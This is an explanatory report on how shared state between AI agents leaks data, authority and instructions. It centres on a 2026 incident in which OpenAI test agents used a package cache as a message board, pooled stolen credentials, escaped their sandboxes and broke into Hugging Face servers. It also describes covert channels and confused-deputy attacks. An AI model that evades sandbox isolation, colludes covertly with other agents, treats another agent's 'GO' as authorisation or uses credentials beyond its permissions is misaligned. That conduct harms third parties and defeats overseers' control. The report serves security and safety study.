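# Shared state leakage between AI agents and the unintended capabilities it creates

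## What agents share and what can leak between them

An AI agent is a large language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it read files, run commands, search the web or send messages. The model only produces text. Surrounding software turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model, which plans its next action, and this repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents where one can change what another does or knows.

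Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one deliberately connect agents across several business functions. But agents that work for different employees can still affect one another through the documents, calendars and codebases that the employees all use. These hold shared state, which is anything that one agent can write and another can later read. State leakage occurs when shared state reaches or influences an agent, user or task it was not meant for.

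### The kinds of shared state

Conversation context is the text a model receives at each step: the request, the earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. A writing agent and a fact-checking agent share context when they prepare a newsletter in one chat thread. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that in AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents, every member of a group chat reads the same history, so an entry planted near the start reaches all of them for the rest of the conversation.

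With long-term memory, software saves notes from one session and loads them into later ones, so a shopping assistant, for example, need not ask a customer about a nut allergy twice. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains that keeping such state lets an agent avoid repeating work, fit itself to a user or a codebase, and adapt without retraining the model. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that once several agents read and write one memory, its operators face the problems of a distributed database, such as keeping copies consistent and controlling access.

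Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that prove to a service that a request comes from someone authorised to make it. A company may let its invoicing agent and its scheduling agent log in through one service account. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation using such an account can identify the agent at fault but still have no way to trace it to an accountable person.

Files and configuration are the most familiar kind of shared state. For example, one coding agent writes a project's build commands into a text file in the project folder, and the next agent reads the file when it starts.

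Supporting services are easy to overlook because designers tend to think of them as background infrastructure. A package cache, for example, keeps local copies of software libraries so that machines without internet access can install them, and every agent in a company may fetch from the same one. If agents can also write to the cache, they can pass information through it as they could through any other shared store. In the months before an incident in July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a package service as a message board, using a shared credential that the company had issued for downloads.

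### What can cross

Data, authority, instructions and know-how can travel between agents through shared stores. Data is the clearest case. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) describes a customer service agent that loads one customer's account balance to answer a question and then mentions it to a different customer.

Agents that share a credential also share the authority it carries, since anyone with a copy of a password can act with it. In another of Siu and colleagues' examples, an agent finds an administrator's credential while debugging a database in a development environment. Four days later, without any outsider's involvement, it uses the same credential for an unrelated check on the live system. Careless code can also leak credentials. Chen (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, analysed 17,022 skills, which are add-on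 packages for agents, from the marketplace SkillsMP and found credential leaks in 520 of them. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Agent frameworks copy whatever a program prints into the model's context, so a line that a developer wrote to check a login can expose the password to the model. An agent also passes on its authority when it delegates work to another agent, often in full. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a retrieval agent with the subtask "summarize" should not inherit the right to write.

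A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, which makes them hard to tell apart. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training alone can never guarantee that a model will keep the two separate. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the agent will read, such as white text on the white background of a research paper. The model may then act on the planted text as if its user had written it, for example by reading confidential files and sending them to someone else.

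Some outside instructions are legitimate. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants the agent to act on "bake at 350°F". Siu and colleagues therefore count an outside instruction as injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. In one of their examples, a recipe page specifies which payment card to use, and the agent buys the ingredients with it. The purchase serves the task, so it does not count as injection under this definition, but they still regard it as a violation because only the user should choose the card.

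Know-how is a working method, such as a plan, a script or a sequence of commands that succeeded once. Agents can store these methods and reuse them, sometimes, as Ding and colleagues observe, in situations where the methods no longer fit. Sharing methods between agents creates a further problem because access rules cover files and services but seldom cover methods. An agent may have had permission to run certain commands for months and lacked only the right order. A script from another agent can supply that order, giving the first agent a new capability without changing its permissions.

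### Permission, authority and capability

A permission is an action that the access rules directly allow an agent to take. Authority is everything the agent can bring about, whether directly or through other agents and services. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two Unix users, Alice, who may read the file /etc/passwd, and Bob, who may not. If Alice may talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends both on Alice's permissions to read the file and talk to him, and on what she does. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both notions for a small object-oriented language.

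An analyst who knows only the permissions can trace every path along which an effect might travel. If there is no path, the analyst can reliably rule the effect out; otherwise it remains possible. Knowing how Alice behaves can rule out some of the remaining effects. For an ordinary program, the analyst can learn this from the code. A language model's behaviour depends heavily on the text it has just received, so for agents the estimate based on permissions alone is often the only dependable one, and it can leave a very wide range of effects possible.

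Alan Karp gave a shorter example in reply to Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, a mailing-list thread about the two words. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. The server shows the file's contents to every visitor, although a check of permissions alone would suggest that secrets are safe there. Karp added that a user's authority changes whenever the service behind it behaves differently, even if the user's permission stays the same. Among agents, a new model or a new note in shared memory could suddenly cause such a change.

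*AuthorityLens* (2026) compares 13 configurations of three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI) by which of 599 outcomes each makes possible. OpenCode's Build and Plan configurations matched on every outcome, even though they have different permissions and workflows.

A capability here is something an agent or group can actually do, given its permissions, tools, data and know-how. An agent that has authority to restart a server but lacks the right command does not have the capability to restart it. In computer security, "capability" has an older and quite different meaning. It is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants use of it, and "capability token" is the safer term for it.

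Miller and Shapiro explain the use of such a token with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. The program needs access to everything the user can read and write, because those names could refer to any of the user's files. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the open files to the program as capability tokens, so the program needs access to nothing else.

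### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from about 1977. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX and had it record the statistics in a file there.

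The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence to write there and allowed it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to keep extending the list. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers finished it, and became wrong when the staff added the licence. The compiler then held authority from both the customer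 and the company, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources of authority.

Capability tokens solve this problem. The company gives the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging file. A customer who can't access the billing records has no token for those records to give the compiler.

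A confused deputy, then, is a program that uses authority held for one party on behalf of another. Siu and colleagues state the condition for an agent with a set R of permitted pairs, where (x, y) in R means that x may access or influence y. The agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

One example is an employee who asks an agent for a list of all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query.

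If R holds only direct permissions, the condition also rules out Karp's web server, which is supposed to read a file for visitors who aren't allowed to read it themselves. In the same mailing-list thread, Mark Miller described the confused deputy as one form of excess authority, where a participant has more authority than somebody intended. On that reading, R has to record what access was intended, including access through an intermediary, and few organisations have written that down.

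Siu and colleagues restrict their framework to one agent acting for one user. Reid and colleagues describe the same failure between agents, where an agent without a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorized. They consider language models especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

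### Sharing or leakage, accident or attack

Bhattarai and Vu describe a harder case than the customer whose balance reaches a stranger. An agent serving a research group keeps a shared "playbook" of methods that work. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent records the member's preferred methods and parameters there. Later, a colleague asks what the group is working on, and the agent's summary of the playbook reveals the member's unpublished project.

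The playbook was meant for sharing methods, and the same entry that helps a colleague set up an experiment also reveals the direction of the research. Deleting the entry would remove the benefit along with the leak. One could also argue that members of a group should know about each other's work, in which case nothing leaked. Whether the entry counts as a leak depends on its scope, meaning the users, tasks and period for which it is valid. The agent in the example had no way to record a scope and wrote down whatever improved its performance.

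Leakage can also happen without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and a file system. OpenAI's model o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, looked for the list at o3's request and created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

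Hardy's account leaves open whether the customer wanted to wipe out a bill or was curious what would happen. The compiler would have done the same in both cases. Intent matters more for estimating how often such a thing will happen, because an attacker searches for the one harmful combination and can repeat it, rather than finding it by chance.

Acceptable steps can also combine to cause harm. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later opens the whole repository to every user of the machine. Each step can serve its task, but together they expose the file. If two agents with access to the same repository take one step each, a reviewer who checks either agent alone may find nothing wrong. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that approving each action does not amount to approving the whole, and that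 a monitor which watches agents one by one and never raises a false alarm will miss some violations. In one case from the paper's own experiment, which had competing agents and no adversary, a monitor of delegated work missed harm done through an authorised action.

The worry is older than language models. *Robust Composition* (2006), a Johns Hopkins doctoral dissertation, starts from the observation that programs written by different people may damage each other's work in unforeseen ways when they are combined to cooperate. Agents make such damage harder to predict, because a model can use almost any text it reads in a new way. When does sharing give a group of agents a capability that nobody designed?

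## Agents in separate sandboxes that met through a package cache

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and meant it to work alone. But the agents found one another through a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the intrusion. No outside attacker took part, and no human directed the agents.

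Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted the participants from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which they examined over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their inquiry mainly covers July 7 to 13, and most of what is known about events before and after comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

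The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task names a weakness in a program that the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents needed software packages, so they had access to Artifactory, a commercial package cache that OpenAI hosted internally, partly to limit contact with the public internet. Many sandboxes logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

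### From a missing file to a message board

Agents had written stray files to Artifactory since at least April 20, but the message board grew out of two training tasks in May. OpenAI describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet on May 8 using documents on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent's sandbox had no internet access. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory.

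Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, agents exploring the service found such notes and began to add their own. The credential OpenAI had issued for installing packages also let them write files that the other agents could read, so none of them had to exploit a software flaw.

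On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. A team inside OpenAI noticed the board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. On June 11, the company began training a more persistent research model, which was later responsible for most of the intrusion. That model could read messages left by earlier models, according to Willison (2026), whose chronology *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

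On June 26, an agent exploited another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential, which a second agent used to create a lasting administrator account. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's responders traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

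### A repair that left the common space

The agents' traffic grew until Artifactory failed late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator account and add-on programs that no employee had installed. Over July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the path agents had used to become administrators, and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuild also erased the messages, but only as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not yet know that a message board existed or understand why it mattered.

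The tests resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

The rebuilt service still had what a message board needs, a place where every agent could leave something and every other agent could find it, although OpenAI had treated the credential and the flaw as the fault. Agents could create folders in its cache without the old credential and give them any name. Other agents saw the names when they listed the contents, so agents could use the names as messages without breaking out of their sandboxes. Wijk and colleagues note that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages and that, as they understand it, the makers of Artifactory did not design it to keep users' activity separate.

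Erasing the messages also did not remove what the models had learned. The research model was trained while the first board was in use, which may have prepared its agents to see a cache as a way to exchange messages. But they did not simply repeat a known method. The agent that founded the main July board discovered that it could create folders, spent seven hours on its task, concluded that the task was impossible, and only then thought of using folder names to ask for help. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board by a different method about five hours earlier.

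### What the agents pooled

The founder's first message asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Requests were common that first evening, and the sharing of information and ideas later took over. Wijk and colleagues used automatic rules to sort most of the entries from July 7 to 13:

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
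| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or calling for a pause | 3,810 |
| Automatic status logs | 3,115 |

Agents also shared credentials on the board. On July 9 the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next morning another agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that people had exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the credentials to the board. Every agent that read the post could now act as any of the 14 users, although OpenAI had not changed the agents' permissions inside its own systems.

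Agents often built on what other agents had found. Early on July 9, an access key appeared on the board with instructions for breaking into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. About five hours later, agents were running their own code there, and the program became a shared gateway to the internet. On July 11, the agent that had found the 14 credentials discovered how to make a Hugging Face server return its own files, including a credential for Hugging Face's production systems. That credential was on the board within half an hour. An agent in a separate test run used it to obtain a login for Hugging Face's cloud storage and reported on the board that the login worked. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public, used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

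Working habits spread too. Agents set up personal mailboxes, announced holds on shared equipment and vetoed one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of July 13 at least 19 agents had published keys. Another set of agents found the board after that date and adopted the practice from the messages there.

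Agents also passed instructions to each other. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that the user had not asked for this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although neither agent had the authority to approve the action. By Siu and colleagues' definition, this counts as injection even though the message came from another of the company's own agents.

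Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. When one agent proposed e-mailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Wijk and colleagues found that such ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

### The intrusion and its discovery

After an agent published a working copy of the file-reading method on July 11, hundreds of agents left other projects to use it. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. By then about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

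The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, and within 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

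In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues later found that most of the agents were more interested in information about how the test was scored. Many had no clear idea how the break-in would help with their own task and hoped to find something useful for the group.

At about 1:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It made the connection on July 20, when the two companies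 compared stolen credentials. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), about eight weeks passed between when OpenAI first saw forbidden internet access and its public disclosure.

### Keys left in the cache

The contents of OpenAI's cache were still accessible while Hugging Face was repairing its systems. On July 13, agents had again gained administrator rights over Artifactory, this time by obtaining the secret key the service uses to sign its administrator credentials. They left key material and a program for using it in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in.

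On July 19, agents in a separate test run, running on a different internal model from the one behind the intrusion, found these leftovers. They used them to make a new administrator credential, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI reports that this access led to administrator control of a group of machines in its cloud and to tokens for the service that stores its secrets.

The July 19 agents found both the key and the method for using it in the cache, so they did not need to repeat the work that had exposed the key. No access rule restricted either to the run that had produced it. Deleting the accounts that earlier agents had created would not have stopped them, because anyone with the key could always make a new credential. When OpenAI's responders cleared the service on July 20, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts.

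### Weighing the causes

The incident required several things to happen together. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduces it, divides it into the same four steps as OpenAI's conference talk, starting with stray test files in shared infrastructure and a request for help from an agent that noticed them. The study argues that the combination of behaviours was egregious, although some of the individual behaviours were not.

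*Benchmark Contamination* points out that Artifactory was both the channel between the sandboxes and the way out of them. This makes the effects of shared state and software flaws hard to separate, but the dates help. The May board didn't depend on a flaw, so the agents could still have communicated through a fully patched Artifactory, though they couldn't have reached the internet. After the July rebuild, agents reached the internet about 16 hours before the first post on a new board, so at least some of them could get out without a board's help. Giving each agent a private copy of the same flawed service would have stopped them from communicating, but any agent that found the way out on its own could still have used it.

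Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to search. The agents of May 8 and May 12 both lacked a file they needed, and the founder of the July board had concluded that its task had no solution. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

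Some of that difference probably arises because agents stop once they solve their task, so those with impossible tasks search longer and are more likely to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents took part more often when they had larger reasoning budgets. Persistence and impossible tasks thus combined to increase participation, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the rest. Without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, we can't tell how much more likely the research model was to join.

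OpenAI also suspects that its own training contributed to the behaviour. It teaches models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In past training records, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had communicated through improvised channels, and training had then reinforced the habit. During one training run of the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from the official tool. This is plausible, but the records show only that the behaviour grew during training. Testing the explanation would require training a comparable model without the collaboration exercises.

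An experiment with another company's model suggests that agents can start coordinating without such training. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) placed 70 agents built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. One configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for them to start coordinating on it. The Haiku agents learned of the board from that line, whereas OpenAI's agents had to discover or invent theirs, so the experiment doesn't show how readily Haiku agents would turn a package cache into a message board.

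The agents' instructions also mattered. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions.

Commentators disagree about which cause deserves most attention. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, sees an ordinary failure of security design, in which supposedly isolated agents could all reach one component with network access. He notes that designers of modern web browsers assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, and limit the damage in advance. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls securing only the test environment a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes.

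The repair left the common space in place, and the agents were back within two days. Their relapse on July 8 is therefore little evidence of how they would have fared in sandboxes that shared nothing, and it does not prove Cotra right. Horatau's diagnosis better explains why hundreds of agents could act together, though motive explains why they went looking. Agents that look as hard as these did will test whatever shared component remains.

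### Whether the group could do more than one agent

OpenAI says that pooling work across separate runs let the agents do far more than any one of them might have achieved alone. Wijk and colleagues more cautiously list several results that even long-running agents of similar skill would probably not have reached alone, including a set of shared tools for reaching the internet and an automatic record of when sandboxes crashed and restarted.

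The best evidence concerns experiments that could end the run of the agent performing them. On July 9 an agent reported that its sandbox had crashed and come back, and asked whether others could make this happen. Another agent, which had little of its budget left, volunteered to try. It announced the test and never returned. Within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. An agent working alone could have run the same test, but it would not have been there to learn the result. Here the record stayed on the board after the agent was gone, so the rest of the group learned from the test.

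Handing over unfinished work had a similar effect. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed it a file of notes, and the newcomer then coordinated much of the group, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

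However, single agents carried out some of the hardest steps. On July 9 two agents independently gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox, and one agent found both the 14 credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. The group also wasted effort. Agents hurried others along because they predicted waves of sandbox restarts that never came. They overwrote one another's work, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before carrying it out. In the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never achieved their main aim of getting credit for impossible tasks, and the investigators could not tell how much coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them.

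There was also no proper comparison. Measuring the board's effect would require running the same model on the same tasks with the same total budget, with and without a common store. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model after the incident. They also relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They warn that the agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was.

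*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites the days of sustained teamwork as a reason to deliberately set similar agents to work on a useful problem, and reports success where its authors' earlier tools had failed. This makes it more plausible that pooling helps, but does not show how much it helped in July. The case for a group advantage is strongest where it does not depend on measurement. When one agent finds credentials, all of them can use them immediately, and when an experiment ends the agent that ran it, only the surviving agents can benefit from the results.

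### OpenAI's changes to isolation

On July 20 OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory and then removed the service from that environment. It required every research workload there to run in its own small virtual machine, and at first blocked all their outbound network access. Five days later it halted all work with the research model.

The long-term design assumes that an attacker may compromise any sandbox, supporting service or machine. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole group of machines. OpenAI now forbids such code from reaching the internet directly or through another service, as had been possible through Artifactory. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services, and has begun using its own models to search for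 gaps. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stop when a task turns out to be broken.

Most of these measures are meant to keep agents from escaping their sandboxes. The plan covers contact between agents in less detail, although that is where isolation first failed. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* goes further and recommends that builders of test environments keep shared services out of the sandbox entirely, because a rule against using them failed. OpenAI has not gone that far, and high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service when a particular job needs it.

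A cache of that kind can connect agents even if none of them has permission to write to it. The smaller board that came before the main one in July worked this way. Agents requested web pages with made-up names, Artifactory stored the names with its other lookups, and other agents read them there. Security engineers call this a covert channel. Closing it would require hiding each sandbox's requests from the others, as well as controlling what the cache may fetch.

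## How a shared store joins the permissions of two agents

A company runs two agents. Agent R checks accounts. It can read customer records and write notes. Agent S books deliveries with outside couriers, and can read notes and send email to anyone. While each has its own notes folder, no customer record can leave the company through them, because R cannot send anything out and S has nothing confidential to send. Then someone merges the two folders so that S can see which deliveries to hold back. The permissions now look like this:

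| | Customer records | Shared notes | Outside email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent R | read | write | none |
| Agent S | none | read | send |

To find the possible flows, draw a point for each agent and each resource. A permission to read becomes an arrow from the resource to the agent, and a permission to write or send becomes an arrow from the agent to the resource. Before the merger, the drawing has two separate pieces:

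customer records → R → R's notes

S's notes → S → outside email

The merger turns the two folders into one point and joins the pieces:

customer records → R → shared notes → S → outside email

S still has no permission to read customer records. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, S has gained authority without gaining a permission.

Confidential data travels along the path only if R copies it into a note and S repeats it in an email. Neither step requires an attacker. R might write "hold the delivery to 14 Elm Road, customer is in hospital" so that S can reschedule, and S might give the courier the reason out of politeness. Each log looks harmless on its own, because R's shows a helpful note to a colleague and S's shows an email based on a note that S was allowed to read.

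In this example, data can flow from R through S to the outside, but nothing from outside can reach R, because S neither receives email nor writes notes. If the company later lets S do both and lets R read the shared folder, a stranger's email could carry instructions through S to R, which handles customer records. R could then follow those instructions and write customer data to the folder, and S could email it out.

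Agents can join permissions without a shared folder if one creates another. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) models groups in which an agent starts subagents and passes on all, part or none of its memory. It proposes, among other rules, that a subagent should hold only the memory its mode of inheritance allows and use only the resources its role allows. Suppose R reads the customer records, then starts a subagent that inherits all of its memory and has a role that includes email. The subagent can email the records from its inherited memory without breaking either rule. The paper also proposes trimming inherited memory to fit the subagent's role. That would close the path if whoever trims the memory considers what the subagent can send as well as what it needs to know.

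### How fast the combinations grow

Suppose ten agents each have one private source of data and one outlet. If the agents are isolated from each other, there are ten paths from a source to an outlet, one through each agent. If all ten can read and write a shared store, data from any source can reach any outlet, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 paths. For n agents, the store raises the number of paths from n to n². Adding an eleventh agent therefore creates 21 new paths instead of one.

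A designer can easily miss this growth because the store adds only 20 arrows to the diagram, one in and one out for each agent. Connecting every pair of agents directly would take 90 one-way links, and somebody would probably question them. Restricting access to the store reduces the number of paths. If five of the agents can only write to it and the other five can only read it, there are 25 paths between agents, plus the ten inside them.

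Shared credentials produce a different kind of growth, in the number of permission combinations available to individual agents. Suppose each of the ten agents holds three permissions and no two agents hold the same one, so there are 30 in all. Each agent's three permissions form three pairs, which gives 10 × 3 = 30 pairs across the ten agents. If the agents pool their credentials, every agent can use all 30 permissions, which form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Some harmful acts need three permissions, and the number of such triples rises from 10 to 4,060.

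When agents share only notes, each agent keeps its own permissions, so at least two agents must act to combine those permissions harmfully. When they pool credentials, as with the 14 Hugging Face logins on the July message board, one agent can do this alone.

Companies usually have different people create and approve payments so that nobody can invent an invoice and pay it. An agent with both permissions could do this, and shared notes can let two agents do it without sharing credentials. If the creating agent writes a note that reads "finance has checked this invoice" and the approving agent accepts it, the creating agent has in effect made both decisions, and the approving agent is its confused deputy.

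Most pairs of permissions are harmless. An agent that can read the canteen menu and book a meeting room gains no new capability from having both permissions. A pair becomes dangerous mainly when one permission produces what the other needs, or when somebody separated the two on purpose. The 435 pairs are therefore the most a reviewer has to consider, not an estimate of the risk. A group with 435 pairs and no access to money may be much safer than a group with three pairs, one of which combines creating and approving payments.

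### Confinement and covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Existing techniques could stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but it was harder to stop it from passing on the data it needed to do its work. Lampson named this the confinement problem. He observed that a customer who gets wrong results at least has evidence of them, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. R is in the same position as the service because it must read the records to check accounts.

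Lampson listed ways a service could pass data to its owner. It could remember the data until the owner next called it, write the data to a permanent file, write it to a temporary file that the owner reads before it is deleted, or send a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary its processor use, which a second program could detect from changes in the machine's speed.

His most surprising example uses a file that the service may only read. Some operating systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The owner's attempt to write therefore fails while the service has the file open and succeeds once the service closes it, which gives the owner one bit. With three such files, one for the bit and two for signalling "sent" and "received", the service can transmit any amount of data.

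In the drawing of R and S, a read permission appears as an arrow from the file to the agent, but with this kind of lock the agent can also influence whoever writes the file. An analyst who finds no path in the drawing can rule out a leak only if the drawing includes every such side effect. Lampson doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to list all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

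He sorted his examples into storage, legitimate and covert channels. A storage channel is storage that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels include the bill, and covert channels are those nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the processor. The stored web lookups that some of OpenAI's agents used to communicate in July were a storage channel under this scheme. Engineers now also use "covert channel" for hidden uses of storage.

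Total isolation would prevent leaks, but a program that keeps no memory between calls and never calls another program can't do much. Lampson's more practical rule is that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. This rule works poorly for the two agents. Confining R would require confining S too, because S reads R's notes. But S's job is to write to outsiders, so the company would instead have to trust it never to repeat the wrong thing.

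Lampson proposed letting the customer determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. For example, the customer could work out the bill in advance, and the system could slow the service down or add meaningless disk activity until its load matched the customer's specification. Lampson conceded that this might take a lot of resources and suggested limiting how much a covert channel could carry as a less demanding alternative. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*. According to a summary in lecture slides from Purdue University, a system can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing the covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably. To block timing signals, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity, and users could still measure time with a clock on the wall.

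The agents in the July incident could communicate through folder names, so they didn't need a more elaborate channel. As long as such easy channels exist, closing them matters more than masking processor load.

### Whether a right can leak

The table for R and S stays fixed, but many real tables change during the work as agents create files, grant one another access and start subagents. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether one can predict, from the starting table and the rules for changing it, if a given right could appear in a cell that didn't already contain it.

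The access matrix is a table with a row for every subject (an active party, such as a running program) and a column for every object. Subjects also count as objects, since one program may have rights over another. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The matrix changes only through commands, which check that certain rights are present and then perform a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

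A command leaks a right when it enters the right in a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. The starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. By this definition, an owner who deliberately shares a file also leaks a right, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. This advice is hard to apply to agents, because an agent that has behaved reliably may later read a planted instruction.

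They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

- Each cell of the tape has its own subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
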